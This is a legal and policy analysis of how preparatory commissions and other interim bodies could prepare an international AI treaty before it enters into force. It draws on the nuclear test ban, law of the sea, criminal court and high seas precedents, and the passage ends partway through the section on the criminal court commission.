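# Who decides in the interim bodies that prepare an international AI agreement before it enters into force

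## What is an interim body, and why might an AI agreement need one?

A treaty between many states rarely becomes law on the day governments sign it. Parliaments have to approve it and some governments hesitate, so it takes months or years for enough states to consent. Meanwhile, somebody has to prepare the organisation that will run the treaty. An interim body is any body that acts for a planned treaty or organisation before the treaty enters into force (becomes binding on the states that have accepted it). The most common kind is the preparatory commission, a group of states that prepares the permanent organisation and normally dissolves once that organisation starts work.

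States have set up such commissions for several treaties, including the 1996 ban on nuclear tests and the 2023 agreement on biodiversity in the high seas. Researchers now propose agreements that would limit or inspect the development of the most advanced AI systems, and such a treaty could face the same gap between signature and legal force. The members of its interim body might write the tests, hire the testers and choose the monitoring equipment while few states had accepted the treaty as binding. Few authors have addressed that case directly, so any forecast has to rely on the record of older treaties and the wording of AI proposals.

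### From negotiation to the first conference

The general rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). States negotiate a text and then adopt it, which settles the wording. At an international conference, adoption takes two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority picks a different rule. Elsewhere, every state that helped draw up the text must agree. Adoption does not yet commit any state to carry out the treaty.

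The next step is signature. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains that a state signing most multilateral treaties signals that it intends to consent later, but takes on no positive obligations under the treaty. Once it has signed, however, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

Ratification is the act by which a state that has signed a treaty consents internationally to be bound by it. The government must deposit a formal instrument with the treaty's depositary, often the UN Secretary-General; a vote in the national parliament is not enough. The time between signature and ratification lets states win approval at home and pass any laws they need, and there is generally no deadline. A state that never signed can usually accede, which has the same effect as ratification but takes a single step.

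A treaty enters into force when its own conditions are met, and only then do the states that consented to it become parties. The drafters choose those conditions. If they include no clause on entry into force, every negotiating state must consent. The parties later hold their first conference, adopt the working rules and take charge of the permanent organisation.

An interim body usually works between signature and that first conference. Signatories of the nuclear test ban created theirs on 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature. The high seas commission is due to end when the first conference of the parties closes, about a year after the agreement's entry into force.

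Diplomats use "PrepCom" for both a preparatory commission, which prepares a finished agreement for use, and a preparatory committee, which prepares for the negotiation of one. Only the commission counts as an interim body here. Just Security's *The Crimes Against Humanity Treaty Advances with First Preparatory Committee* (2026) reports that the committee that met in New York in January 2026 lays the groundwork for a conference that will negotiate a treaty from 2028. It has no adopted text to implement, and states were still proposing new crimes to include. The high seas agreement had both kinds of PrepCom. A committee recommended elements of a draft text, and years later a commission prepared the finished agreement for use, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026).

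### What interim bodies do

The work runs from office administration to engineering. A long list of tasks stands in CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), the founding text of the test ban commission. The commission had to organise itself first: elect officers, adopt rules of procedure, appoint an executive secretary and hire a provisional staff from among nationals of signatory states. It also had to draft what the future organisation would need on its first day, including:

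- an agenda and rules of procedure for the first conference
- a budget and work programme for the first year, and a scale of contributions
- staff rules and a detailed staffing plan
- arrangements for electing the first Executive Council
- a headquarters agreement with the host country.

The commission's largest task was verification, which means checking whether states keep to the treaty. It was to write an operational manual for each monitoring technology, draw up a manual and an equipment list for on-site inspections, develop a training programme for inspectors, and test the monitoring network. It could also run the network provisionally "as necessary" before the treaty was in force. CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission* lists 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in the network and puts verification at about 80% of the budget.

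The high seas commission has had less to do, mostly preparing documents for the first conference to adopt. By April 2026 it had agreed how to bring an information-sharing platform and a special fund into operation, and had heard bids from Belgium, Chile and China to host the secretariat. It ran out of time to agree on the conference's rules of procedure, the terms of reference for subsidiary bodies and the financial rules, so it passed those on with the disputed wording in brackets.

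An AI treaty with inspections would probably need something closer to the test ban model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says that many of its numbers would need further study and that such details might plausibly stay out of the agreement itself. It cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country worked out the specifics of inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Someone has to settle the details that the drafters of an AI treaty leave open. If that work starts before the treaty enters into force, it falls to the interim body, which then decides a good part of the treaty's practical content.

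### Six rights that often come apart

A state's "say" in an interim body consists of six separate decision rights: to sit (attend as a participant), to speak, to propose a text or a candidate, to vote, to block a decision, and to elect the officers who chair the meetings and organise the work. The right to block depends on the decision rule. Under consensus, a decision is adopted without a vote if no member formally objects, so one objection is enough to block it. If the body votes, blocking a decision takes enough members to deny it a majority.

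The high seas commission shows how a state can hold some of these and lack others. The United Nations opened it to all member states, but after 20 September 2025, or on the agreement's entry into force if that came sooner, only states and regional organisations that had signed or formally accepted it could take decisions. From then on, a UN member that had done neither could still sit and speak, but could no longer vote or block a decision by withholding its consent. It could have helped to elect the officers, though, because the commission chose its co-chairs and bureau in June 2024, before the restriction applied. According to the UN record of the debate, a delegate explaining the arrangement to the General Assembly called it a balance in which every delegation takes part in the work, and signatories and parties decide.

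Observers may attend and usually speak, but they cannot vote or block consensus. The draft of the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2024), let accredited non-governmental organisations attend formal meetings, receive official documents and address delegates through a limited number of speakers.

Governments in the crimes against humanity committee fought over electing officers, though it sounds like the least important of the six. Russia challenged the choice of chair within five minutes of the opening, and a dispute over the bureau, the group of officers around the chair, lasted until the second week. It ended in the session's only vote, in which Ukraine's candidate received 126 votes, Slovenia's 112, and Russia's 74, short of the 83 needed. Just Security attributes the intensity of the dispute to the bureau's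 next role, which is to preside over the session that adopts the rules for the negotiating conference, including how states decide when consensus fails.

### Equality and legitimacy

Two ideas recur in arguments about how to share out these rights. Sovereign equality is the principle, in Article 2(1) of the UN Charter, that states are equal in law whatever their size or power. The law of treaties builds on it. The preamble of the 1969 convention lists it among the principles of international law, and under Article 34 a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Equality in law does not mean equal influence, and whether it requires equal votes in every body is disputed.

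Legitimacy has two senses, which people often confuse. A body is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to decide, for instance because those it affects agreed to its powers or had a fair part in its choices. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if states and publics believe it has that right. A body can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. An interim AI body might have a valid mandate that a major AI power refuses to recognise, or it might be widely trusted even though it excludes states with a good claim to be heard.

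### How long the gap lasts

The dates of the two treaties show how far the interim period can vary.

| | Nuclear test ban | High seas biodiversity |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 10 September 1996 | 19 June 2023 |
| Opening for signature | 24 September 1996 | 20 September 2023 |
| Preparatory commission created | 19 November 1996 | 24 April 2024 |
| Condition for entry into force | Ratification by 44 listed states, then 180 days | 60 ratifications, then 120 days |
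| Entry into force | Not yet | 17 January 2026 |
| First conference of the parties | Not yet | Scheduled for 11–22 January 2027 |

According to United Nations dates, the high seas agreement took almost 31 months to go from adoption to entry into force, with close to another year before the parties meet. This followed nearly two decades of talks (SDG Knowledge Hub, 2026). The nuclear test ban treaty started faster, with 142 signatories by early March 1997, less than six months after it opened for signature (CTBTO, 1997). Thirty years later it is still not in force, because any one of 44 listed states can block it by not ratifying. Much of the difference comes from the conditions each treaty set for entry into force, and the drafters of an AI treaty would have to make the same choice. Requiring every leading AI state to ratify would protect each of them from being bound alone, but it would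 also give each a veto over entry into force.

Advances in computing during such a gap could make an AI agreement harder to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause frontier AI, the development of the most capable systems. The follower catches up partly through its own research and partly by absorbing what the leader already knows. Cooperation holds as long as the monitoring needed to deter secret development costs no more than either country gains from the pause. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated could reach the frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, the countries can sustain cooperation until month 18.9. Verified safety research, matched on both sides, extends that to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8.

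The high seas agreement took longer to enter into force than the first two of those periods, and about as long as the third. The comparison is suggestive but rough. Gan's months come from a model whose calibration could be wrong, and do not measure AI progress directly. They also run from the start of a pause. If the pause began only when the agreement entered into force, slow ratification would not use up any of those months, although AI development would continue unrestrained in the meantime. A pact between two governments could also become binding far faster than one that needs sixty ratifications.

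### The case for starting early, and its price

Another reason for haste is that the tools for verifying an agreement are not ready. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed ways to locate AI chips, to confirm that a data centre is not running a large training run, and to check that an evaluation tests the right model. They conclude that the vast majority need years of research and development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop monitoring mechanisms built into chips, then a further 4 years to deploy them widely enough. If this work began only when an AI treaty entered into force, and that took as long as it did for the high seas treaty, the mechanisms would be in wide use about eight to ten and a half years after states adopted the AI treaty.

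That does not show that an interim body must do the work. Governments and research institutes can build prototypes without a treaty, and Scher and Thiergart point out that many of the mechanisms would also serve domestic regulation. They also think that physical inspections could begin immediately if states granted access. The case for an interim body is stronger for things that rivals have to build together. One item on their list of early work is a mutually trusted data centre, where a verifier could re-run part of a country's declared computing work without leaking its secrets. Every side has to believe that the facility is secure, and other countries would find it hard to trust one that a single government had designed alone, so a joint body is the natural place to develop it.

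Instead of setting up an interim body, states could try to shorten the wait before an agreement enters into force. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a two-stage agreement, in which the first stage ends once states have specified what adequate preparation for advanced AI would look like. It follows the model of the ozone treaties, whose founding convention contained no binding cuts in emissions. The paper suggests that restrictions on AI could apply from the first stage, because AI development is fast and exponential, whereas ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear. A short opening treaty might need less preparation and enter into force sooner, but its members would still have to decide who writes the second stage.

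When an interim body starts work early, many of the states making its decisions may not yet have consented to be bound by the treaty. The high seas commission held its first two working sessions in April and August 2025, before the agreement had its sixtieth ratification. When the agreement entered into force, it had 145 signatories and 83 parties, so at least 62 states with a say in the commission's decisions had not yet accepted the treaty as binding. Some may never do so. The time between signature and ratification exists partly so that parliaments can review what their governments have signed, but an interim body may settle many questions before they finish.

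Much of this can still legally be changed. The test ban manuals are drafts for the first conference to approve, and so are most of the high seas documents. In practice, though, the test ban conference inherits offices, staff and hundreds of monitoring stations that would be expensive to replace. When interim choices persist in the permanent body because they are too expensive to reverse, this is usually called lock-in. States that join an AI treaty late could find the testing methods fixed and the specialists already hired, quite possibly from the few countries that have them.

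The risk varies by task. A draft inspection manual or a prototype chip monitor can be discarded with little loss, so the case for starting early on them is good even if only a handful of states have ratified. Giving inspectors from other countries access to a developer's unreleased model is riskier, because a later vote cannot undo what they have learned about how it works.

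## What can an interim body lawfully decide before the treaty is in force?

An interim body can usually decide how to run itself and what to recommend to the future parties. It can require a government to open a developer's model to inspectors only if that government has consented in some binding form, and it almost never has direct power over the developer. The basic rules come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which is dated 23 May 1969 and entered into force on 27 January 1980.

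### Duties before entry into force

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges a signatory not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose. It puts the same duty on a state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force, unless entry into force is unduly delayed. The duty only requires restraint, and its limits are vague. Suppose an AI treaty required every party to declare its stock of AI chips. A signatory would probably breach Article 18 if it moved its chips to secret sites so that nobody could ever count them, but probably not if it continued training models as before. It would not have to admit inspectors in either case.

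Under Article 24(4) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, some clauses of a treaty apply from the day states adopt its text, without any further agreement. These include clauses on how states ratify, what the depositary does and when the treaty enters into force. The article also covers "other matters arising necessarily before the entry into force", and a lawyer could argue that this includes a clause creating a preparatory commission. It would be much harder to argue that it includes a power to test AI models, since a treaty can enter into force without anybody having tested a model.

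Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose duties on outside states without their consent, and Article 35 requires that consent to be express and in writing. The interim body cannot override these rules by vote, however large the majority.

Article 25 is the main way an interim body can gain real authority over states. It allows provisional application, which means that states apply a treaty, or part of one, before it enters into force. The treaty must provide for this, or the negotiating states must agree to it in some other way.

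### How provisional application works

The most detailed guidance is the International Law Commission's *Draft guidelines and draft annex constituting the Guide to Provisional Application* (2021). The commission is a group of legal experts that helps the UN General Assembly develop and codify international law. Its Guide does not bind states, though most of it describes law that already binds them. The UN General Assembly (2021) took note of the Guide that December and drew governments' attention to it.

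States can agree to provisional application in several ways. They can write it into the treaty, conclude a separate treaty about it, or adopt a resolution at a conference or in an international organisation. A single state can also declare that it will apply the treaty, but the other states must expressly accept the declaration. Syria once made such a declaration about the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no clause on provisional application. No party objected, but under the Guide a lack of objection is no longer enough.

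An interim body might try to start provisional application by its own resolution. The International Law Commission says such a resolution must reflect the agreement of the states concerned, and that those states must consent. On that reading, the states in the majority could start provisional application among themselves but could not impose it on a state that voted no.

Provisional application creates a legally binding obligation unless the states have agreed otherwise. They must perform it in good faith, and a state that breaches it bears international responsibility, as it would for breaching a treaty in force. States can provisionally apply only part of a treaty. The Guide's commentary mentions clauses that set up monitoring mechanisms, which may operate during provisional application. States could therefore start inspections under an AI treaty early and leave other provisions, such as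 limits on training, for later.

Provisional application is not durable. It ends for a state when the treaty enters into force for that state, or when the state notifies the others that it does not intend to join. A state may also stop on other grounds, such as a serious breach by another state, and may do so even while it still plans to ratify. The commission decided against a fixed notice period, partly to keep the arrangement flexible, but added that treaties with institutional arrangements call for sufficient advance notice. Rights, obligations and legal situations that arose before provisional application ended normally continue afterward.

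Provisional arrangements can also last a long time out of habit. Governments have extended the provisional application of some commodity agreements beyond the agreements' own end dates, even though those agreements never entered into force.

A state that has agreed to provisional application cannot use its own law as an excuse for failing to perform. It also usually cannot escape its obligations by arguing that its officials had no authority to agree, unless their agreement manifestly violated a fundamental rule of its domestic law. But states can write domestic limits into the agreement. A free trade agreement between the European Free Trade Association and southern African states allows provisional application only where a state's "constitutional requirements permit". With a similar clause in an AI treaty, a government whose constitution requires a vote in parliament could stay out of provisional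 application until the vote.

### Five ways to found the body

How an interim body is founded determines what it can do in its own name. Legal personality lets an organisation sign contracts, own property and hold rights. Immunities protect the organisation and its staff from lawsuits, and often from searches by national authorities. The table shows the usual pattern, but a founding text can change it.

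| Founding method | Who consents, and when | Legal personality | Funds | Immunities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution of the signatories | Signatories at a meeting after signature; later ones by signing | Yes, if the resolution grants it | Dues from signatories, plus gifts | Mainly from an agreement with the host state |
| Annex to the treaty | Negotiating states when they adopt or sign the text, if the annex applies early | Yes, if the annex grants it | As the annex provides | From the annex or a host agreement |
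| Separate interim agreement | States that join it, when they sign or ratify it | Yes, if the agreement grants it | Contributions that its members agree | From the agreement, where domestic law gives effect to it |
| UN General Assembly resolution | UN members collectively, on adoption | Usually none of its own; it acts through the UN | UN budget or voluntary gifts | Those of the UN, for UN staff |
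| Informal arrangement | Whoever takes part, for as long as they wish | None | Hosts and volunteers | None of its own |

The nuclear test ban commission shows how much legal power a resolution of the signatories can give an interim body. According to CTBTO, the resolution gave the commission standing as an international organisation and the authority to make international agreements. It concluded a host agreement with Austria, and its secretariat opened in Vienna on 17 March 1997, four months after the commission was founded. A state automatically becomes a member by signing the treaty, and members owe annual dues. Failure to pay within 365 days of the request affects a member's right to vote.

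A signatory with no positive duties under the treaty can still owe dues, because the resolution imposes its own duties. Governments considering signing an AI treaty would need to read both the treaty and the resolution, especially if the dues paid for a large testing laboratory.

A treaty annex is part of the treaty, so it has no force before the treaty does unless the drafters say otherwise. Under a special clause in the 1956 statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the annex creating a preparatory commission took effect on the day the statute opened for signature. Drafters of an AI treaty who preferred an annex would need to include a similar clause or have the annex apply provisionally.

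A separate interim agreement is itself a treaty and can enter into force on its own terms. The interim bodies for CERN (the European physics laboratory) and Intelsat (the satellite organisation) were based on such agreements. An interim agreement is probably the strongest basis for early testing of AI models, because the states that join can set binding terms on access, secrecy and liability. But it may save little time if it needs approval by the same parliaments as the main treaty.

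The General Assembly created the high seas commission by resolution, and it could do the same for another treaty before any state had signed it. That commission took its procedure from the conference that had negotiated the agreement, and its main output, according to the United Nations, is recommendations and a final report for the first conference of the parties. An Assembly resolution can set up and staff a body, but it cannot oblige a member state to give access to a laboratory, because the Assembly mostly makes recommendations outside the UN's internal affairs, such as its budget.

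### A secretariat that could start before anyone signs

A current case combines informal meetings with a planned General Assembly mandate. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has drafted the founding statute of an advisory centre that would help states, mainly poorer ones, handle legal disputes with foreign investors. Between December 2024 and December 2025, interested governments met in Bangkok, Yerevan and Paris to prepare the centre. Any state could join, including online. According to UNCITRAL's *Summary of the third meeting on the operationalization of the Advisory Centre* (2026), the meetings could take no decisions because UNCITRAL had set them up as an informal process.

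They were still influential. The Paris meeting recommended that members pay for the centre according to their UN assessment rates, with caps from 1% of the budget for the poorest countries to 10% for the largest contributors. It also recommended that the statute enter into force only after 20 states or regional organisations had joined, including at least five least developed countries, and their maximum contributions could cover the whole budget. ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), by observers from a Russian legal research centre, reports that UNCITRAL's formal session in July 2026 agreed on an approach to the contributions. Governments could not choose between Bangkok and Rabat for the headquarters, so they left the location out. The UN Information Service confirms that the finished draft now goes to the General Assembly for adoption.

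An interim secretariat is supposed to do the remaining work. It would start once the Assembly had adopted the statute and donors had provided the money. Under the timetable discussed in Paris, the Assembly could adopt the statute in December 2026, and a signing ceremony might follow in mid-to-late 2027. The secretariat could therefore work for months for an organisation whose statute no state had yet signed.

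The secretariat's planned powers are modest. UNCITRAL's *Issues relating to the operationalization of the Advisory Centre* (May 2026) lists outreach to governments, preliminary talks with host states and donors, and drafts of the first budget, the staff rules and the rules of procedure. The Governing Committee, made up of the centre's future members, would then decide whether to adopt the drafts. The earlier Paris summary envisaged that the secretariat could also conclude preliminary agreements, subject to the committee's later approval, but the May paper mentions only drafting and preliminary negotiation. Participants in Paris also agreed that the secretariat should not recruit the centre's director or staff.

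The secretariat would have no separate legal existence. Three extra staff would work inside the UN's International Trade Law Division, at an estimated cost of $707,154 a year, funded entirely by voluntary contributions. As UN staff, they would presumably have UN immunities, but the centre's own immunities would be left for its Governing Committee to address later. The secretariat would report to UNCITRAL, which could recommend that the Assembly close it, to prevent it from continuing indefinitely.

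Even the choice of the UN Secretary-General for this job was not settled in May. The draft decision that UNCITRAL prepared for the July session put the paragraph making that choice in square brackets, which usually mark text that governments have yet to agree on.

### Internal decisions, recommendations and duties on others

Many disputes over interim powers are easier to resolve when decisions are sorted by whom they are meant to bind. The founding text normally gives an interim body enough authority to make internal decisions, which cover its budget, staff and procedure. These decisions bind members in their dealings with the body. Though lawful, they can still be hard to undo later.

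Recommendations have no legal force until the future parties adopt them, but they give an advantage to whoever writes them. Under the advisory centre's draft statute, the Governing Committee first seeks consensus and otherwise decides by a four-fifths majority. The secretariat's draft rules and any rewrite of them would both need that majority, so slightly more than a fifth of the members voting could block a rewrite. If neither version passed, the Committee would have no rules, which puts pressure on members to accept the secretariat's draft.

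Some tasks are hard to classify. For example, UNCITRAL wants the interim secretariat to help the treaty's depositary determine whether the conditions for entry into force have been met. This help is nominally administrative, but a wrong count could lead states to treat the treaty as binding too early or too late.

An interim body needs a further source of authority to place duties on states or companies. The test ban commission gets much of its access through facility agreements with the countries that host its monitoring stations. Those countries' consent has allowed it to build a worldwide network for a treaty that is not in force. Companies' duties normally come from a domestic statute, a licence or a contract, so even a binding international decision usually reaches them through a government.

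### An invented case: testing an unreleased model

Suppose that 40 states have signed an AI treaty and 12 have ratified it, too few for it to enter into force. The treaty's testing article requires each party to ensure that developers on its territory give an international inspectorate access to their most powerful models before release. The signatories have passed a resolution setting up a preparatory commission with legal personality and a mandate to hire staff and try out testing methods. A developer plans to release a new model in two months. The commission votes 30 to 10 to test it.

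The vote can authorise the commission's staff to prepare a test and spend money on it. Whether anyone has to give the staff access depends on where the developer is based.

The commission has its strongest case for access if the home state applies the treaty provisionally. That state must be applying the testing article, not just the clauses on meetings and budgets. It owes the duties in that article only to other states that are applying the article provisionally or that the treaty already binds. Because the treaty gives the permanent inspectorate access, the states must also have agreed that the commission may act in its place. If they did not, the home state could reasonably refuse the commission access while accepting the testing article.

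If these conditions are met, the state must provide access, but it still needs a domestic law that lets it compel the developer. Without one, inspectors cannot get in if the developer refuses, and the developer may have broken no law. The state would still be in breach, because it cannot use the missing law as an excuse unless the agreement allowed for domestic limits. Governments that want early testing would have to pass the domestic law before they start provisional application, or at the same time.

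The state could also give notice that it no longer intends to join. If the treaty sets no notice period, the state's duty to provide access might end before the test begins. Requiring a notice period longer than a typical test would prevent this. If the state left after a test, the commission's duty to keep the results secret would probably survive, since the default rule in the Guide preserves obligations that arose before the state left. Drafters would do well to state in the treaty that this duty continues.

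The commission has no power to require a test in a state that has only signed the treaty, though it can request one. Refusing one test would rarely defeat the treaty's object and purpose, because the inspectorate could test the model after entry into force. The argument that refusal would defeat them is stronger if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Even then, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties concerns acts of the state, and it is doubtful that a government breaches it merely by failing to stop a company. The state would still have to pay its dues to the commission. Its delegate's vote for the test would be weak evidence that the state had accepted a duty to provide access, unless the decision was worded as an agreement to apply the treaty's testing article.

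Under Article 34, the commission has no authority in a state that has neither signed nor agreed to apply the treaty, even if every other government supports the test. The state could still consent to this one test in a written agreement. It could also agree to apply the treaty provisionally, which the Guide accepts even for a state that took no part in the negotiations. Its own regulator might also test the model under domestic law and share the results.

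In all three places the developer could invite the testers in under a contract. The contract would need to specify which version of the model they may examine, for how long, who sees the findings and who pays if the weights leak. The commission can sign such a contract because it has legal personality, whereas an informal group would need a government or institute to sign for it. Domestic law can still obstruct the testing, for instance if export controls or secrecy rules forbid the developer to show foreign staff how the model works.

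In the advisory centre talks, one concern was that immunity for the centre's staff could leave the two sides of a dispute on unequal terms. A developer has a similar worry, because if the testers are immune from lawsuits, it needs an arbitration clause or a waiver to enforce their promise of secrecy. But without immunity, a court in one country might order the testers to hand over what they learned in another.

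Voluntary access is the quickest way to arrange a test, and for most interim bodies it may be the only way. But the developer can choose what to show and can usually refuse the next request. If the commission finds a dangerous ability, it can warn the developer and, if the contract allows, governments, but only a government with the power under its own law can stop the release.

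## How have interim bodies open to all signatories, or to all states, worked?

An interim body has little legal power over states outside it, so its usefulness depends heavily on which governments take part. Four preparatory commissions admitted every signatory, or almost every state. They prepared the nuclear test ban, the seabed mining rules of the law of the sea convention, the International Criminal Court and the high seas biodiversity agreement. None gave the great powers reserved seats or extra votes. They differ mainly in whether a government had to sign the treaty before it could take part in decisions.

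Two of the four bodies gave a role to states that had signed only the Final Act, the document that records what a negotiating conference did. These states could observe in the law of the sea commission and were full members of the criminal court commission. Signing a Final Act does not commit a state to the treaty. According to a United Nations record of the day the law of the sea convention opened for signature, signatures on the Final Act only acknowledged that the proceedings had taken place.

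| Commission | Who votes | Who observes | Decision rule | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 onward | Every signatory, unless its dues are more than 365 days late | Founding text does not say | Consensus; otherwise a simple majority on procedure and two-thirds on substance | When the first conference of the parties closes |
| Law of the sea, 1983–1994 | States that signed or acceded to the convention, and Namibia | Those that signed only the Final Act | Left to the commission's own rules | When the first session of the seabed authority's assembly closes |
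| Criminal court, 1999–2002 | States that signed the Final Act, and others invited to the Rome conference | International and non-governmental organisations | Left to the commission; it adopted its main texts by consensus | When the first meeting of the court's assembly closes |
| High seas, sessions 2025–2026 | Almost any state until 20 September 2025, then only signatories and parties | Invited organisations; after that date, non-signatory states could speak but not decide | Consensus first, then two-thirds on substance | When the first conference of the parties closes |

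### Membership on signature: the nuclear test ban

A state needs only to sign the treaty to be a full member of the test ban commission, because the founding resolution, as published by CTBTO, does not require ratification. The United States and China signed in 1996 and have not ratified, yet each has the same vote as a state that has. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023 but not its signature, so it remained a full member.

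India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed the treaty and have no vote in the commission. The treaty still cannot enter into force without them, because they are among the 44 listed states that must ratify it. According to CTBTO, the 44 states took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Three of the states that can stop the treaty therefore have no part in preparing it.

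Members are supposed to decide by consensus. If they cannot, the chair must postpone the vote for 24 hours and keep looking for agreement. After that, procedural questions need a simple majority, and substantive ones need two-thirds of the members present and voting. When members disagree about whether a question is substantive, the commission treats it as substantive unless two-thirds vote otherwise. This prevents a bare majority from passing a contested decision by calling it procedural. A single state could not defeat a substantive proposal if 150 members voted, because that would take 51 votes.

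A member that loses its vote over unpaid dues regains it when it pays. The commission can waive the penalty if circumstances beyond the member's control prevented it from paying. A member without a vote keeps its seat and can still speak, but the founding text does not specify whether it can still block consensus. If it can, the penalty reduces its influence only when the commission votes.

With this structure the commission has built most of a worldwide monitoring system. By the mid-2020s it had certified about nine in ten of the planned stations and laboratories, and the network had detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. National tsunami centres also receive the network's data in near-real time under agreements with the commission.

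However, signatories have chosen which parts of the commission's work to support. In 2001 the United States stopped paying for work on on-site inspections but kept funding the monitoring network. It could do this without leaving the commission, and the commission could not make it ratify the treaty.

States that have ratified the treaty have one forum of their own. A majority of them can ask the UN Secretary-General to call a conference on how to speed up entry into force, and these conferences have taken place every two years since 1999. The ratifying states can use them to appeal to the states whose ratification is still needed, but cannot bring the treaty into force without those states.

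States that ratify the treaty gain almost no extra rights in the commission. The American case gives little support to the idea that this easy membership removed a reason to ratify. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when the commission was less than three years old, because senators doubted that other countries' cheating could be detected and that the United States could keep its own weapons reliable without tests. Reserving votes in the commission for states that ratified would probably not have outweighed those concerns. The commission's monitoring network later addressed part of the concern about detection, which would not have been possible if the commission had waited for ratification before building it.

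### The law of the sea: votes and mining claims for signatories

The conference on the law of the sea made both votes and commercial privileges depend on signing the convention. It adopted the convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, which had requested the vote, voted against. It objected mainly to the rules for mining the deep seabed, which the convention placed under a new International Seabed Authority.

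The Final Act (United Nations, 1982) provided for a preparatory commission once 50 states had signed or acceded. That threshold was met on the first day, when 119 states signed. States that signed only the Final Act could "participate fully in the deliberations" as observers, but could not take part in decisions. The United Kingdom and West Germany became observers. The United States could have done the same, but it stayed away and refused to pay its share of the commission's costs, which the regular UN budget covered. Under the test ban's rules, by contrast, only signatories pay.

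Some governments and companies had already spent large sums looking for polymetallic nodules, lumps of metal-rich rock on the ocean floor, and wanted assurance that they would not lose their sites while the treaty awaited ratification. The conference therefore adopted a second resolution that let this commission register them as "pioneer investors", a power that most interim bodies lack. The resolution named France, India, Japan and the Soviet Union, which could apply for themselves or for their companies, and four consortia of mostly Western firms. Developing countries could qualify later.

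To register, an investor had to have spent at least $30 million before 1983, or before 1985 for a developing country, at least a tenth of it on the site it claimed. A state that had signed the convention had to certify the spending. A company from a non-signatory state therefore could not register unless it came under the effective control of a signatory.

To get a mining site, an applicant proposed an area big enough for two mines, split it into halves of equal estimated value and gave the commission its data on both. Within 45 days, the commission reserved one half of its choice for the future authority, which could mine it through its own company, the Enterprise, or together with developing countries. The applicant received the other half, up to 150,000 square kilometres, and had to give back at least half of that area in stages over eight years.

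The pioneer then had the exclusive right to explore its area and test equipment there, but not to mine commercially. In return it paid a $250,000 application fee and owed $1 million a year from the date of allocation, payable once the authority approved its plan of work. It also had to train staff chosen by the commission, accept the convention's obligations to transfer technology, and explore the reserved half on request, with its costs refunded at 10% interest.

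Once the convention was in force, the permanent authority had to honour the commission's decisions and approve a registered pioneer's plan of work if it complied with the rules. The state that had certified the pioneer only needed to have signed the convention for exploration to start, but it had to become a party before the plan could be approved. If it failed to ratify within six months of notice that an application was pending, its status lapsed. The authority's council could extend that deadline once, by up to six months, with a three-quarters majority.

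After years of disputes over overlapping sites, the commission registered India in August 1987, and France, Japan and the Soviet Union that December. China, South Korea and a consortium of mainly eastern European states followed by 1994, bringing the total to seven. None of the four named Western consortia registered. Their members came from eight countries, three of which had not signed: the United States, the United Kingdom and West Germany. Losing access to the scheme hurt mining companies, but it did not persuade those three governments to sign.

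The commission's other drafts also had an early advantage. A British delegate noted in a United Nations record of the conference that the authority would provisionally apply the rules the commission had adopted. The authority would therefore begin work under texts on which only signatories had voted.

However, the commission could not change the convention, and its mandate required any action on its final report to conform to the text. Western governments objected to that text, so joining the commission as full members would not have given them what they wanted. In 1990 the UN Secretary-General opened informal consultations, in which the United States took part. These produced the solution, a 1994 agreement that rewrote much of the seabed regime just before the convention entered into force that November.

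The 1994 agreement used provisional application to bring in states that had not yet ratified it. A state that was applying the agreement but was not yet a party could be a provisional member of the new authority, with the same rights and duties as other members, including the right to vote and the duty to pay its share of the budget. Provisional membership lasted until November 1996, but the authority's council could extend a state's membership by up to two years if satisfied that the state was trying in good faith to join.

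The United Kingdom was a provisional member before it acceded to the convention in 1997. The United States remained a provisional member until the final deadline in November 1998, when it lost its seat. Provisional membership brought in the United States, which had boycotted the commission, and the fixed end date stopped it from voting indefinitely without accepting the treaty. But the arrangement could not guarantee ratification. The United States has never ratified, and the authority lost a large contributor when the period ended.

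An AI treaty could use something like the pioneer scheme, for example by letting an interim body certify testing laboratories whose status the permanent organisation would have to recognise. Laboratories might then invest early, and governments would have a reason to ratify. But early signatories could decide who held the certificates before most states had a vote. Seabed pioneers had to share their data and give up half of their proposed areas, and certificates for AI testing would need comparable conditions and probably an expiry date.

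### Opponents at the table: the criminal court

The criminal court commission went further and let in states that opposed the treaty. Its founding text, in a United Nations document on the Rome conference, gave membership to states that had signed the conference's Final Act or been invited to the conference. States could join without signing the court's treaty, the Rome Statute. The conference had adopted the statute in July 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States voted against it but could still be a full member of the commission.

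At Rome the United States had sought a guarantee that the court could not try citizens of a state outside the treaty without that state's consent. The statute did not provide one, mainly because it lets the court try crimes committed on a party's territory whatever the nationality of the accused. The commission could not amend the statute, but it was drafting the elements of crimes, which set out what prosecutors must prove, and the rules of procedure and evidence. Both texts mattered a good deal to a government worried about unjustified prosecutions of its soldiers.

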